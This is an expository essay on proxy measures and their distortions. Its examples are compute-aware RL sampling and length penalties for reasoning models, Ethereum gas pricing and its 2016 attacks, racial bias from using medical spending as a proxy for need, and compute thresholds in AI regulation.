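Training a model on its attempts also costs computation, and more for longer attempts. Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, ask which attempts the algorithm should use for its updates, and derive an exact formula for the loss when it chooses by a proxy. The formula uses these terms:

- cᵢ is the cost of computing the update from attempt i.
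- Gᵢ is the largest size that update (its gradient) can have.
- pᵢ is the probability of drawing attempt i, out of n attempts.

The algorithm divides each update by npᵢ, so that the attempts it rarely draws count for more and the average update stays correct. One step uses C(p) = Σpᵢcᵢ compute on average. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to S(p) = (1/n²) ΣGᵢ²/pᵢ, which measures how noisy the updates can be. Total compute is therefore proportional to J(p) = S(p) × C(p), which is lowest when pᵢ is proportional to Gᵢ/√cᵢ. If two attempts have the same G but one uses four times as much compute, the algorithm should draw that one half as often.

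Call these best probabilities p\*, and let p′ be the probabilities from a proxy. Let sᵢ = pᵢcᵢ/C(p) be the share of the budget that goes to attempt i. Then:

J(p′)/J(p\*) = Σ(s\*ᵢ)²/s′ᵢ

(Mohri and colleagues write the right-hand side as 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the two sets of shares.) The ratio is 1 if the shares match and greater than 1 otherwise.

A proxy that doubles every cost does no harm, because the common factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Only errors in relative cost cause a loss. Suppose two attempts have the same G and one costs twice as much as the other, but the proxy rates it as four times as costly. The best sampling spends 41% of the budget on the cheaper attempt and 59% on the other, while sampling based on the proxy splits the budget evenly. The formula gives 0.41²/0.5 + 0.59²/0.5, or about 1.03, so training costs about 3%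 more than necessary.

An error of the same size reversed the choice between the short and the long answer in the λ example. Here it only shifts the shares a little. Combining the formula with a standard inequality (Kantorovich's) gives a general bound. If the proxy for cost has distortion D and the values of G are right, the total cost is at most

(1 + √D)² / (4√D)

times the lowest possible. That is 1.03 for a distortion of 2, 1.125 for 4 and about 3 for 100. A proxy that squares costs ranging from 1 to 10 preserves their order, but the total can still be up to 37% too high.

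Multiplying every token count by the same factor changes the penalised reward, because doubling the counts has the same effect as doubling λ, the weight on the penalty. A developer can correct for the doubling by halving λ, but no change to λ can correct errors in the counts' relative sizes.

The formula is exact for J, but J comes from an upper bound on the error, and the main analysis assumes convex (bowl-shaped) functions, which language models don't have. So Mohri and colleagues also tested the method in practice. They measured compute by the number of tokens in the prompt and response, and used the size of the advantage as a proxy for G. With Qwen3-8B, the method matched the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO on AIME problems while using 51% fewer tokens in updates. A comparison more favourable to ordinary GRPO reduced the saving to 17%. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was about the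 same, at 78.8% against 78.5%.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 28% fewer tokens and reached a higher average accuracy, 74.0% against 71.2%. But when the algorithm already discarded questions on which every attempt had the same reward, the new sampling did slightly worse, at 69.8% against 70.6%. Adding noise to the proxy for G did little harm up to a variance of 0.1, but as the variance approached 1, the method fell behind ordinary training. The savings cover only the updates, not the computation used to generate the attempts.

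### Adaptive penalties, user budgets and measured cost

One response to the damage on hard problems is to penalize tokens less on them. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) increase the penalty with the share of attempts that succeed, and report that this moves tokens from easy questions to hard ones and raises accuracy on the hardest. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies λ for correct attempts by a power of the same share. If the power is 1, correct attempts at a question the model solves 20% of the time get a fifth of the usual penalty.

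Lowering λ on hard questions changes the objective as well as the training. A fixed λ of 0.05 already lets a model think longer on hard questions, as long as each extra thousand tokens raises its chance of success by more than five percentage points. A lower λ lets it use more tokens for the same gain, although a token costs no more on a hard question than on an easy one. That makes sense if correct answers to hard questions are worth more, or if it offsets the model's habit of carrying short reasoning over from easy questions.

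Wei and colleagues instead set each question's target length to the average length of the model's correct attempts and penalise attempts that are longer or shorter. This guards against excessive shortening, but it also penalises unusually short correct attempts, which are the best ones under the original objective. Encouraging longer reasoning can also cause problems. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that responded to a length-based reward by repeating itself on hard questions. A penalty on repetition made its reasoning shorter and improved its results.

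Another approach lets the user decide how many tokens an answer may take. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't reliably keep to a budget stated in the prompt, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), but developers can train models to do so. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that puts a requested number of tokens in the prompt and rewards the model for meeting it. *BudgetThinker* (2025) penalises deviation from the budget as a fraction of the budget. *LACONIC* (2026) lets the developer set an average length and adjusts λ during training to hold it there.

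A budget is easier to understand than λ, but someone still has to choose it well. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), raising the limit from 5,120 to 6,144 tokens increased accuracy on MATH-500 from 87.6% to 88.8% while adding only six tokens to the average answer. A budget is also still measured in tokens, which suits a customer who pays by the token, but as a proxy for energy it has the same relative errors as before.

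Developers could avoid those errors by penalizing measured seconds, joules or dollars, including the time that tools take, but these measurements vary for reasons unrelated to the answer. Suppose two correct attempts of 1,000 tokens take 9.9 and 10.1 seconds because other jobs are running on the same machine. If they are the only two in the group, GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1, so the training signal from that group is entirely noise.

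One compromise is to penalize each token read, each token generated and each second a tool runs at fixed rates based on average measurements, which removes most of the noise. Developers can also train with a token penalty and compare only the finished models by measured cost, as Liu and colleagues did with thinking time. Training could still shift work into tools, but a measurement that included the tools would reveal the shift.

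## Gas charges for computation on Ethereum

Ethereum is a network of computers, called nodes, that keep a shared record of accounts and run programs known as smart contracts. Anyone can ask the network to run a program, and every node that checks the record must then run it. To keep people from overloading the nodes, Ethereum charges a fixed amount for each instruction, measured in a unit called gas. The amount is meant to reflect the time, memory and storage the instruction uses on a node. This resembles charging a reasoning model fixed rates for tokens and tools, except that Ethereum's users pay in money and some of them are hostile.

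*Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) calculates the gas for a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the answer. Three instructions that supply numbers use 9 units of gas in total, the multiplication uses 5, and the new storage uses 20,000. Every transaction also uses a flat 21,000, so the total is 41,014. The user's fee is this total times the price per unit of gas, which depends on demand. At the median price around the end of 2019, the fee was about 5 cents.

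Gas is therefore both a compute count and the basis of a price. Ethereum also limits the total gas in each block, a batch of transactions that the network now handles every 12 seconds. If gas tracked running time closely, this limit would ensure that nodes could finish one block before the next arrived. Here the objective V is the time a node needs, and the proxy P is gas.

### Why relative charges matter

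If Ethereum doubled every charge and also doubled the block limit, exactly the same programs would fit into a block. What matters is how the charges compare with one another. Glen, Glen and Silva (2025), in *EIP-7904*, argue that if one instruction consistently takes twice as much effort as another, its charge should be twice as high. (EIP stands for Ethereum Improvement Proposal.) This is ratio preservation, and the charges that Perez and Livshits tested on transactions from 2018 were far from it:

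| Instruction | Gas | Average time (nanoseconds) | Time for 10 million gas (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition | 3 | 82 | 0.27 |
| multiplication | 5 | 97 | 0.19 |
| division | 5 | 476 | 0.95 |
| exponentiation | about 51 | 288 | 0.06 |

Ten million gas of divisions takes 17 times as long as ten million gas of exponentiations.

Ordinary programs mix many instructions, so some of these errors cancel out, but an attacker can write a program that mostly repeats one underpriced instruction. Suppose every instruction takes 1 microsecond per unit of gas, except for one that takes 100 and accounts for 0.01% of the gas in ordinary blocks. Those blocks take only about 1% longer because of the error, so the charges would look accurate in a check on past transactions. A block filled with the underpriced instruction takes 100 times as long as a block that uses the same amount of gas on other instructions.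 The distortion bound covers this adversarial form of Goodhart's law because it depends on the worst-priced instructions, however rarely honest users need them.

### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016, attackers flooded Ethereum with transactions that repeated an instruction for looking up information about other contracts. Ethereum charged only 20 gas for the instruction, though it made nodes search their disks. The attack cut the network's rate of producing blocks by more than half. When Perez and Livshits replayed these transactions, each took around 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. Soon after the first attack, a second used an instruction with no gas charge to create large numbers of accounts, which filled the nodes' memory.

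The Ethereum Foundation (2016) recommended a temporary block limit of 500,000 gas while developers prepared new charges. Lowering the limit shortens the worst possible block in proportion, but leaves less room for honest users. *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) raised the charges for the underpriced instructions. The lookup went from 20 gas to 700, and the previously free instruction went to 5,000. Reading a stored variable rose from 50 gas to 200, according to the security firm ChainSecurity. A later update removed the empty accounts.

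Perez and Livshits compared 100,000 blocks from before the change with 100,000 from after. Gas's correlation with newly allocated storage rose from 0.78 to 0.91, but its correlation with running time stayed at about 0.5. They describe running time as "completely uncorrelated" with gas, which overstates the result. Even a high correlation would not have ruled out another attack.

### *Broken Metre*

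To measure the mismatch between gas and running time, Perez and Livshits replayed two and a half months of transactions and timed each instruction with a modified client, the software a node runs. Instructions that might read from disk were the slowest and least predictable. One lookup instruction used 20 gas and took 768 microseconds on average, about 1,400 times as long per unit of gas as an addition.

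Even an accurate average couldn't fix the charges for such instructions, because their running time depends on whether the data they need is already in the computer's memory. Perez and Livshits ran 100 large generated contracts both ways and found that they ran 24 to 33 times faster with the data in memory, for the same gas. Another measurement study, *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (2019), found that gas charges poorly reflected the resources used to read and write data, and that this put nodes with modest hardware at a disadvantage.

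They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for underpriced programs automatically. It generated valid programs that did nothing useful, timed them, and bred new ones from those that used the least gas per second. An average transaction used about 20 million gas per second on the same machine. The first generation of programs, which already favoured slow instructions, used 1.25 million. By generation 243 the figure was about 107,000, so a block of 9.9 million gas took 93 seconds to run. At the time, a new block arrived about every 13 seconds.

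The choice of starting instructions slowed execution 16-fold, and evolution slowed it a further 12-fold. Progress nearly stopped after 200 generations, perhaps because a program can't be more underpriced than its most underpriced instruction, though the algorithm may also have got stuck at a local optimum.

The programs had evolved on one client, but they slowed down others too. Ten million gas took 76 seconds on Geth, the most widely used client, and 47 seconds on another, Parity. A more powerful machine cut Parity's time to 18 seconds, which was still too slow. Perez and Livshits estimated that an attacker could spend about 74 cents per block to stop nodes on ordinary hardware from keeping up. They tested the programs away from the public network and reported the problem to the Ethereum Foundation before publishing. They had little information about the hardware people used, so it isn't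 clear how many nodes an attack would have affected.

### Charging more for the first read

In December 2019, Ethereum raised the charge for reading a stored variable from 200 gas to 800 and increased several similar charges. Swende and Szilagyi (2021), in *Dodging a bullet*, explain why this wasn't enough. In tests on Geth, an attack that used 10 million gas took about 70 seconds with a lookup that cost 400 gas, and about 38 seconds with a similar lookup that cost 700. The time was roughly inversely proportional to the charge. Cutting the first attack to one second by raising the charge alone would have required a charge of about 28,000 gas, which honest users would also have had to pay.

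One proposal, which developers abandoned, would have added a penalty when a lookup found nothing. But a node has to do the lookup before it knows whether the penalty applies, and by then the program may not have enough gas left to pay it.

In April 2021, Ethereum adopted a solution that raises the gas charge only for the first access to an item within a transaction. Later accesses cost little because the data is probably in memory by then. Ordinary programs often return to the same data, so their total gas rose by less than 1%. An attacker who wants slow reads has to keep requesting new data and pays the higher charge each time.

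Geth's developers had meanwhile added snapshots, a second copy of the accounts in which a node can find an entry directly instead of following a chain of intermediate records. This took about 25 gigabytes of extra disk space. Swende and Szilagyi report these times for an attack that used 25 million gas:

| | Without snapshots | With snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Old charges | 14.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
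| New charges | 3.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

This is good evidence that the mismatch had narrowed, by a factor of about 50 on this test. The software change contributed more than the new charges did. But the test repeats a known attack on one client, and a new search could find a different weakness.

In later tests, Nethermind, a company that develops an Ethereum client, filled blocks with modular exponentiation, an operation used in cryptography. With large inputs, its running time grew faster than its gas charge. Developers responded by raising the charge and speeding up the code before the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025.

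Another rule limits the gas a single transaction can use. This shortens the slowest possible transaction but does little to shorten the slowest possible block, because an attacker can still fill a block with several transactions.

### Separate meters for time and storage

A computation uses a node's processor once, but nodes have to keep newly stored data indefinitely. A single gas figure can't be proportional to both running time and storage unless all programs use the two in the same ratio. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, found that storage writes accounted for 34.9% of the gas spent on running programs on Ethereum in 2025. Ethereum's gas use shifted towards computation as its block gas limit doubled that year. On Base, a network that runs the same kind of programs, storage reads and computation were the largest uses.

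Suppose nodes can handle 2 seconds of computation and 100 kilobytes of new storage per block, and either amount alone uses up the whole gas limit. With a single meter, a block that contains 1 second of computation has room for only 50 kilobytes of storage. Separate meters would let a block hold both 2 seconds of computation and 100 kilobytes of storage.

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, introduces a separate meter for new storage. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists the old and new charges. The old ones worked out at about 313 gas per byte for a new storage slot, 208 for a new account and 200 for program code, though they also covered some of the work of writing the data. A simple payment that created an account had no extra charge. The new meter will charge 1,530 gas per byte in all these cases, so the gas it charges will be a fixed multiple of the storage used if the assumed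 sizes are right.

The charge still has to suit the block limit. *More Meters or More Prices?* (Wu and Leonardos, 2026) explains that 1,530 gas per byte corresponds to 120 gibibytes of new data a year at a limit of 150 million gas. Glamsterdam is due to raise the limit from 60 million to 200 million, which would allow about 160 gibibytes a year at the same charge.

The two meters will share one price per unit of gas, which will rise whenever either meter runs above its target. Wu and Leonardos argue that this wastes capacity. They found that when two increases in the block limit lowered fees in 2025, new storage rose by about 0.34% for each 1% fall in the fee, and computation by only 0.12%. As the limit grows, demand for storage therefore reaches its target first and keeps the price too high for computation to reach its target.

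In the simulations, separate prices allowed 4% to 34% more computation at similar levels of congestion. These figures depend on estimates from only two events, which gave very different results for computation (0.01% and 0.22%). The model also assumes that demand for each resource depends only on that resource's own price. A proposal for separate prices exists, but it isn't part of Glamsterdam. Even with separate prices, the resources would not be fully independent, because running a program produces data that nodes must send to one another.

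### Measuring the charges again

Glamsterdam was also meant to change the charges for ordinary computation. In January 2026, *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904* (Silva, 2026) listed operations whose charges needed to go up. Developers then repeated the tests on clients that could run more work in parallel because of another part of the upgrade. The dashboard *EVM Compute Repricing* shows that none of 74 operations ran slower than 100 million gas per second in the worst case. At that rate, a full block of 200 million gas would take 2 seconds. Silva and Dietrichs now list no changes to these charges.

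The remaining errors in this group are mostly overcharges. According to the dashboard, 67 of the 79 charges it fitted could be lower. An overcharge doesn't help an attacker, but it uses up the gas limit while processors could still do more work. *New gas proposal* (2026), a snapshot of the same kind of analysis, suggests cutting the charge for a division from 5 gas to 2. At 100 million gas per second, 2 gas allows 20 nanoseconds, compared with the 476 that Perez and Livshits measured on older software and a different machine.

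Rounding also distorts charges this small. An operation that takes 14 nanoseconds should cost 1.4 gas, but Ethereum charges in whole units, so it has to either undercharge at 1 gas or overcharge by 43% at 2. Silva and Dietrichs list two proposals for finer units, both declined for this upgrade.

The tests are closer to the theory of bounded distortion than a check on past transactions would be, because they use artificial blocks that stress one operation at a time. *Repricing Methodology* describes setting each proposed charge by the slowest eligible client instead of the average. One client was not eligible, so the proposed charges may be too low for nodes that run it. Testing operations separately can also miss combinations that slow each other down, for example by pushing useful data out of memory.

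The charges for reaching stored data are still going up. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) notes that Ethereum last adjusted them in 2021 and that the stored data has grown a lot since. The Glamsterdam upgrade raises the extra charge for the first write to a storage slot from 2,800 gas to 10,000. In late November, The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that the upgrade was running on one public test network and had no date for the main one. The evidence for the new charges so far comes from benchmarks and replays, and attackers have not yet tested them on the main network.

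### Why charges go out of date

A fixed gas charge for reading data becomes too low as the database grows, and better software can make it too high. Faster hardware also makes charges inaccurate if it speeds up some instructions more than others. For example, a faster disk helps programs that read data but does little for those that only do arithmetic. The survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) therefore recommends treating gas charges as measurements that need updating.

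Frequent updates to gas charges can break existing contracts. Some contracts allow a fixed amount of gas for a step, and that step fails if its charge rises above the allowance. ChainSecurity found contracts with this problem before the 2019 increase. When the Ethereum Foundation replayed past transactions under the Glamsterdam charges, most were unaffected and some needed only a higher gas limit, but a small number failed even with a much higher one. Many contracts can't easily be changed once in use, so a wrong charge is harder to correct than a wrong weight in a company's own software.

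New uses can also change the objective. Some networks built on Ethereum, called rollups, process transactions elsewhere and produce a cryptographic proof that they did so correctly. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the program, and the work is spread differently across instructions. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) measured the processor cycles needed per unit of gas. The median instruction needed 369 cycles, some storage writes needed about 1 or fewer, and modular exponentiation needed up to 2,962.

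Gas therefore has a distortion of at least nearly 3,000 as a proxy for proving effort. Glen and colleagues deliberately left proofs out and based their charges on an ordinary processor. Raising the charge for storage writes makes sense for nodes that have to keep the data. But if a rollup copied the increase, gas would become an even worse proxy for proving effort, because storage writes already need the fewest cycles per unit of gas.

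## Medical spending as a measure of health need

Medical spending failed as a measure of need in US health care without anyone trying to exploit it, whereas slowing Ethereum down requires an attacker to look for underpriced instructions. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

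The extra care comes from high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest need. The objective V is therefore a patient's need for care in the coming year. The proxy P is the patient's total medical spending in that year, which the algorithm predicts from the previous year's insurance claims. The algorithm's inputs include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

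Spending seems a reasonable proxy for health need because insurers already record it, sicker patients usually cost more, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. All had insurance. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

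At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. Based on earlier studies, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

The score was, however, an almost unbiased predictor of spending. Among patients in the top 5%, Black patients later cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so checking the algorithm against its own target would have revealed little wrong.

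Average spending by race would also have been falsely reassuring. Overall spending was 12% higher for Black patients than for White patients, but Black patients had 58% more active illnesses. Annual spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 lower than on White patients with the same specific illnesses.

### Right within a group, wrong between groups

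Spending depends on a patient's need, on whether the patient can get to a doctor, and on what the doctor does. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 per condition on patients in group A and $1,600 per condition on patients in group B. Within each group, spending is proportional to the number of conditions, so it preserves order and ratios. Across the two groups, it has a distortion of 1.25. With a cut-off of $8,000, patients in group A qualify with four conditions, but patients in group B qualify only with five.

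A gap like this matters more when selection is stricter. Suppose need has the same distribution in both groups, its natural logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's spending is 20% lower at every level of need:

| Share of group A above the cut-off | Share of group B above it | Group B's share divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 36% | 0.81 |
| 3% | 1.8% | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 0.046% | 0.46 |

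In this example, taking the top few percent of scores is enough to turn a 20% gap in spending into a 41% gap in selection, without anyone gaming the score.

It's debatable whether this counts as Goodhart's law. The gap between the groups was there before hospitals began selecting patients by spending, and the link between spending and need didn't collapse when they did. The error also lowers the scores of a whole group, so it doesn't average out over more patients as the random noise behind regressional Goodhart would. Better prediction wouldn't remove the error either, because a perfect forecast of spending would reproduce the gap exactly.

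### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms in the same way, each with a different target. One predicted total spending, one predicted avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. For each, they looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
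|---|---|---|---|---|
| total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm trained to predict chronic conditions selected almost twice as many Black patients as the one trained to predict total spending, and the patients it selected accounted for nearly as much avoidable spending.

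Even a health system that only wanted to save money should prefer avoidable spending to total spending as a target. Care management saves money by preventing medical crises, but it increases some other costs, such as primary care. This weakens the best defence of using total spending, which is that spending is the health system's objective. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers do want to predict cost, while others use it as a proxy for need.

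Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The developer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. (Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives 86%, but the counts work out at 84%.)

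This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias, because little else changed. It doesn't show that patients became healthier. In 2019 the new index was still an experiment that the researchers hoped to build into a later version. They also offered other developers free help removing bias, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study.

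### Disagreement over size and cause

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which would not be available when an algorithm makes its prediction. It also never replaced a White patient with a sicker White patient. The increase from 14.1% to 26.7% in the retrained algorithms is still large, and is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

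The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the count, like spending, may understate their need. If so, the true bias is larger than the study's estimates. The laboratory results are useful because they measure severity more directly.

In a recent re-analysis, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the bias into two parts. They used the synthetic data that the original researchers released in place of private records, converted the score into a prediction of chronic illness, and grouped patients by the features that predict illness. They detected no error overall, but the score predicted too little illness for the sickest third of patient-years and too much for the rest.

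Black patients were over-represented in that third, so part of their disadvantage came from an error that also affected White patients. A gap between Black and White patients remained within the third. These two problems need different responses, since a better measure of illness for very sick patients would help with the shared error even without using race. The data are synthetic, though, so the split may differ among real patients.

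Other data suggest the problem isn't limited to one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) found that models trained on a nationally representative survey also inherited racial bias from spending. Simple statistical corrections reduced this bias considerably.

Obermeyer and colleagues give two explanations for why Black patients cost less at the same level of illness. Poverty makes care harder to reach, even for people with insurance, because of problems with transport, work or child care. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or distrust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors and found that the patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors. Their own data can't show how much each explanation contributes to the $1,801 gap.

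*Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) puts more weight on social structure. It argues that methods for explaining a model's output would show that cost matters a lot, but not why cost differs between Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* attributes the failure to the choice of proxy, and argues that a conventional validity check would have approved spending as a measure. That is plausible for a check that pools all patients, but comparing illness by race at equal scores was enough to reveal the problem. The two accounts are compatible, because a new target can direct more nurses to Black patients without removing the obstacles that kept spending on their care low.

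Checking for a bad target doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, were enough for its method to pick the least biased of the three targets above. The check still requires a measure of each patient's health and a record of their race.

### When better predictions of spending make things worse

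Obermeyer and colleagues' *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), advises developers to focus on the target, because an algorithm with a biased target will be biased regardless of its inputs.

The choice of inputs can still change the size of the bias. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes simple and complex models that were trained on the public data from the Obermeyer study to predict spending, then tested on whether they could identify patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. The paper concludes that leaving out inputs can make an algorithm fairer and more accurate about need when only a proxy is available as the target. One likely reason is that an input such as past spending helps predict future spending partly by revealing who has poor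 access to care, which is misleading about need.

Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, faces the same problem on a larger scale. It pays private plans a fixed amount per member, adjusted by a formula that predicts spending from age, sex and diagnoses. The agency in charge used this formula to adjust payments for at least 65 million people in 2024, including some outside Medicare, and has called for more accurate predictions.

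*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses the same kinds of data. It explained 44% of the variation in the logarithm of spending, against 15% for the current formula. It was also more accurate about costs for Black members, 16.0% of whom were in the lowest tenth of actual spending. The new model placed 15.8% of them in the lowest tenth of predicted spending, while the current formula placed 10.1%. But if Medicare used the new model to pay plans, many plans would receive less for Black patients whose spending may be low because they get too little care. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the effects on equity need to be clarified first.

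The current formula partly avoids this because it is less accurate. It predicts the same spending for everyone of the same age and sex with the same diagnoses, so it tends to overestimate the spending of groups that receive less care. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) estimated a similar formula on 4.4 million people. For Black members, the formula's predictions exceeded actual spending by an average of $691 a year.

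Reitsma and colleagues also tested formulas that add a further $518 per Black member, to reflect what similar White members would spend. These fairer payments barely reduced accuracy, mostly because the formula explains so little of the variation in spending. The share it explained fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 12.7%. But the money goes to the plan, which doesn't have to spend it on those members, and gaps in access remain even where payments already exceed spending.

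### When a dollar is worth the same to everyone

Spending can misstate need even if doctors treat all patients alike, because a dollar matters more to some people than to others. A common assumption in economics is that a person's utility, or wellbeing, rises with the logarithm of income:

utility = ln(income)

An extra dollar then adds about 1/income, so it is worth twice as much to someone who earns $30,000 a year as to someone who earns $60,000.

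Suppose both people have full insurance and the same illness, but seeing a doctor means losing $150 in wages. The loss lowers utility by ln(30,000/29,850), or about 0.0050, for the first person and by about 0.0025 for the second. If the visit would raise each person's utility by 0.004, only the richer one goes. The insurer records spending for that person and none for the other, although they have the same need.

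Out-of-pocket prices have the same effect. If a treatment adds 0.01 to utility, the person with $60,000 would pay up to $597 for it and the person with $30,000 up to $299. If the treatment helps the poorer person one and a half times as much, they would still pay at most $447, so ranking the two by what they would pay puts the person who benefits less first.

For small benefits, the most someone would pay is roughly the benefit times their income. P/V is then the person's income, and the distortion across a population is the highest income divided by the lowest. If incomes range from $20,000 to $200,000, willingness to pay has a distortion of about 10. The distortion is close to 1 when one person chooses between small benefits.

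An analyst could correct for this by dividing each person's willingness to pay by their income. But the right correction depends on how quickly a dollar loses value as income rises, which is hard to measure. If its value fell with the square of income, a dollar would be worth four times as much to someone with half the income, and dividing by income would correct for only a factor of two.

Money also preserves relative value only if prices are proportional to benefits, and in medicine they often aren't. A cheap vaccine can do more good than an expensive operation, and two hospitals can charge different amounts for the same scan. A bill for AI output has a similar problem, since it includes the seller's margin as well as the cost of computation. Insurance further weakens the link between price and benefit, because patients who don't pay the bill have little reason to compare the two.

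Comparing people by spending requires that prices reflect what the care is worth and that a dollar matter equally to everyone. An insurer that only wants to forecast its own bills needs neither condition, because dollars are its objective. But if it uses the same forecast to decide which patients get a nurse, it needs both, unless it corrects for the ways they fail to hold.

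## Compute and cost thresholds in AI regulation

A regulator who wants developers to test dangerous AI models before release has a problem like the hospital's. There are too many models to examine each one closely, so the regulator needs an easy way to pick out the few that deserve scrutiny. The objective V is a model's capability, or the harm it could do. The usual proxies P are training compute (the number of operations used to train the model), the cost of development and the developer's revenue. Unlike the hospital's patients, who had good reason to want the extra attention, developers may prefer to avoid it.

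### Where the lines are

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. The consolidated text of July 2026 keeps that figure (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, mitigate their risks and report serious incidents, according to guidelines carried by PPC Land (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

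Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token of text, which covers running the model forwards and then working backwards to adjust it. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Austria's regulator arrived at the same estimate, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The model is therefore above the European threshold but below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs that American rules have used.

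| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOPs | in force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | the same two figures | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | $100 million in training cost | vetoed in September 2024 |

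Illinois was also considering a frontier AI bill in June 2025, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested.

A revenue threshold measures the developer rather than the model. It spares small firms paperwork they may be unable to handle, but Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic thresholds based on company size because small companies can build very influential models, citing DeepSeek as an example. In California, the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a young company with a very capable model but little revenue is exempt from them.

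Compute and cost are closely related. Nvidia's H100 chip does at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10²⁶ operations take at least 28 million chip-hours. If a developer achieves 40% of the peak rate and pays $2 per chip-hour, training costs about $140 million. If the hourly price halves, the same training run costs about $70 million, and a limit of $100 million allows twice as many operations. A limit in dollars therefore loosens as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators adjust it.

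### Why compute predicts capability locally

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, explains on the blog Windows on Theory why the number of operations used in training (FLOPs) might indicate how capable a model is. He compares FLOPs with dollars, which measure wealth fairly well within one place and time but poorly across countries or periods. If all developers train transformers, the design behind most current language models, and follow the same good practice in balancing model size against the amount of text, their models differ mainly in scale. A model trained with more compute will then usually be more capable.

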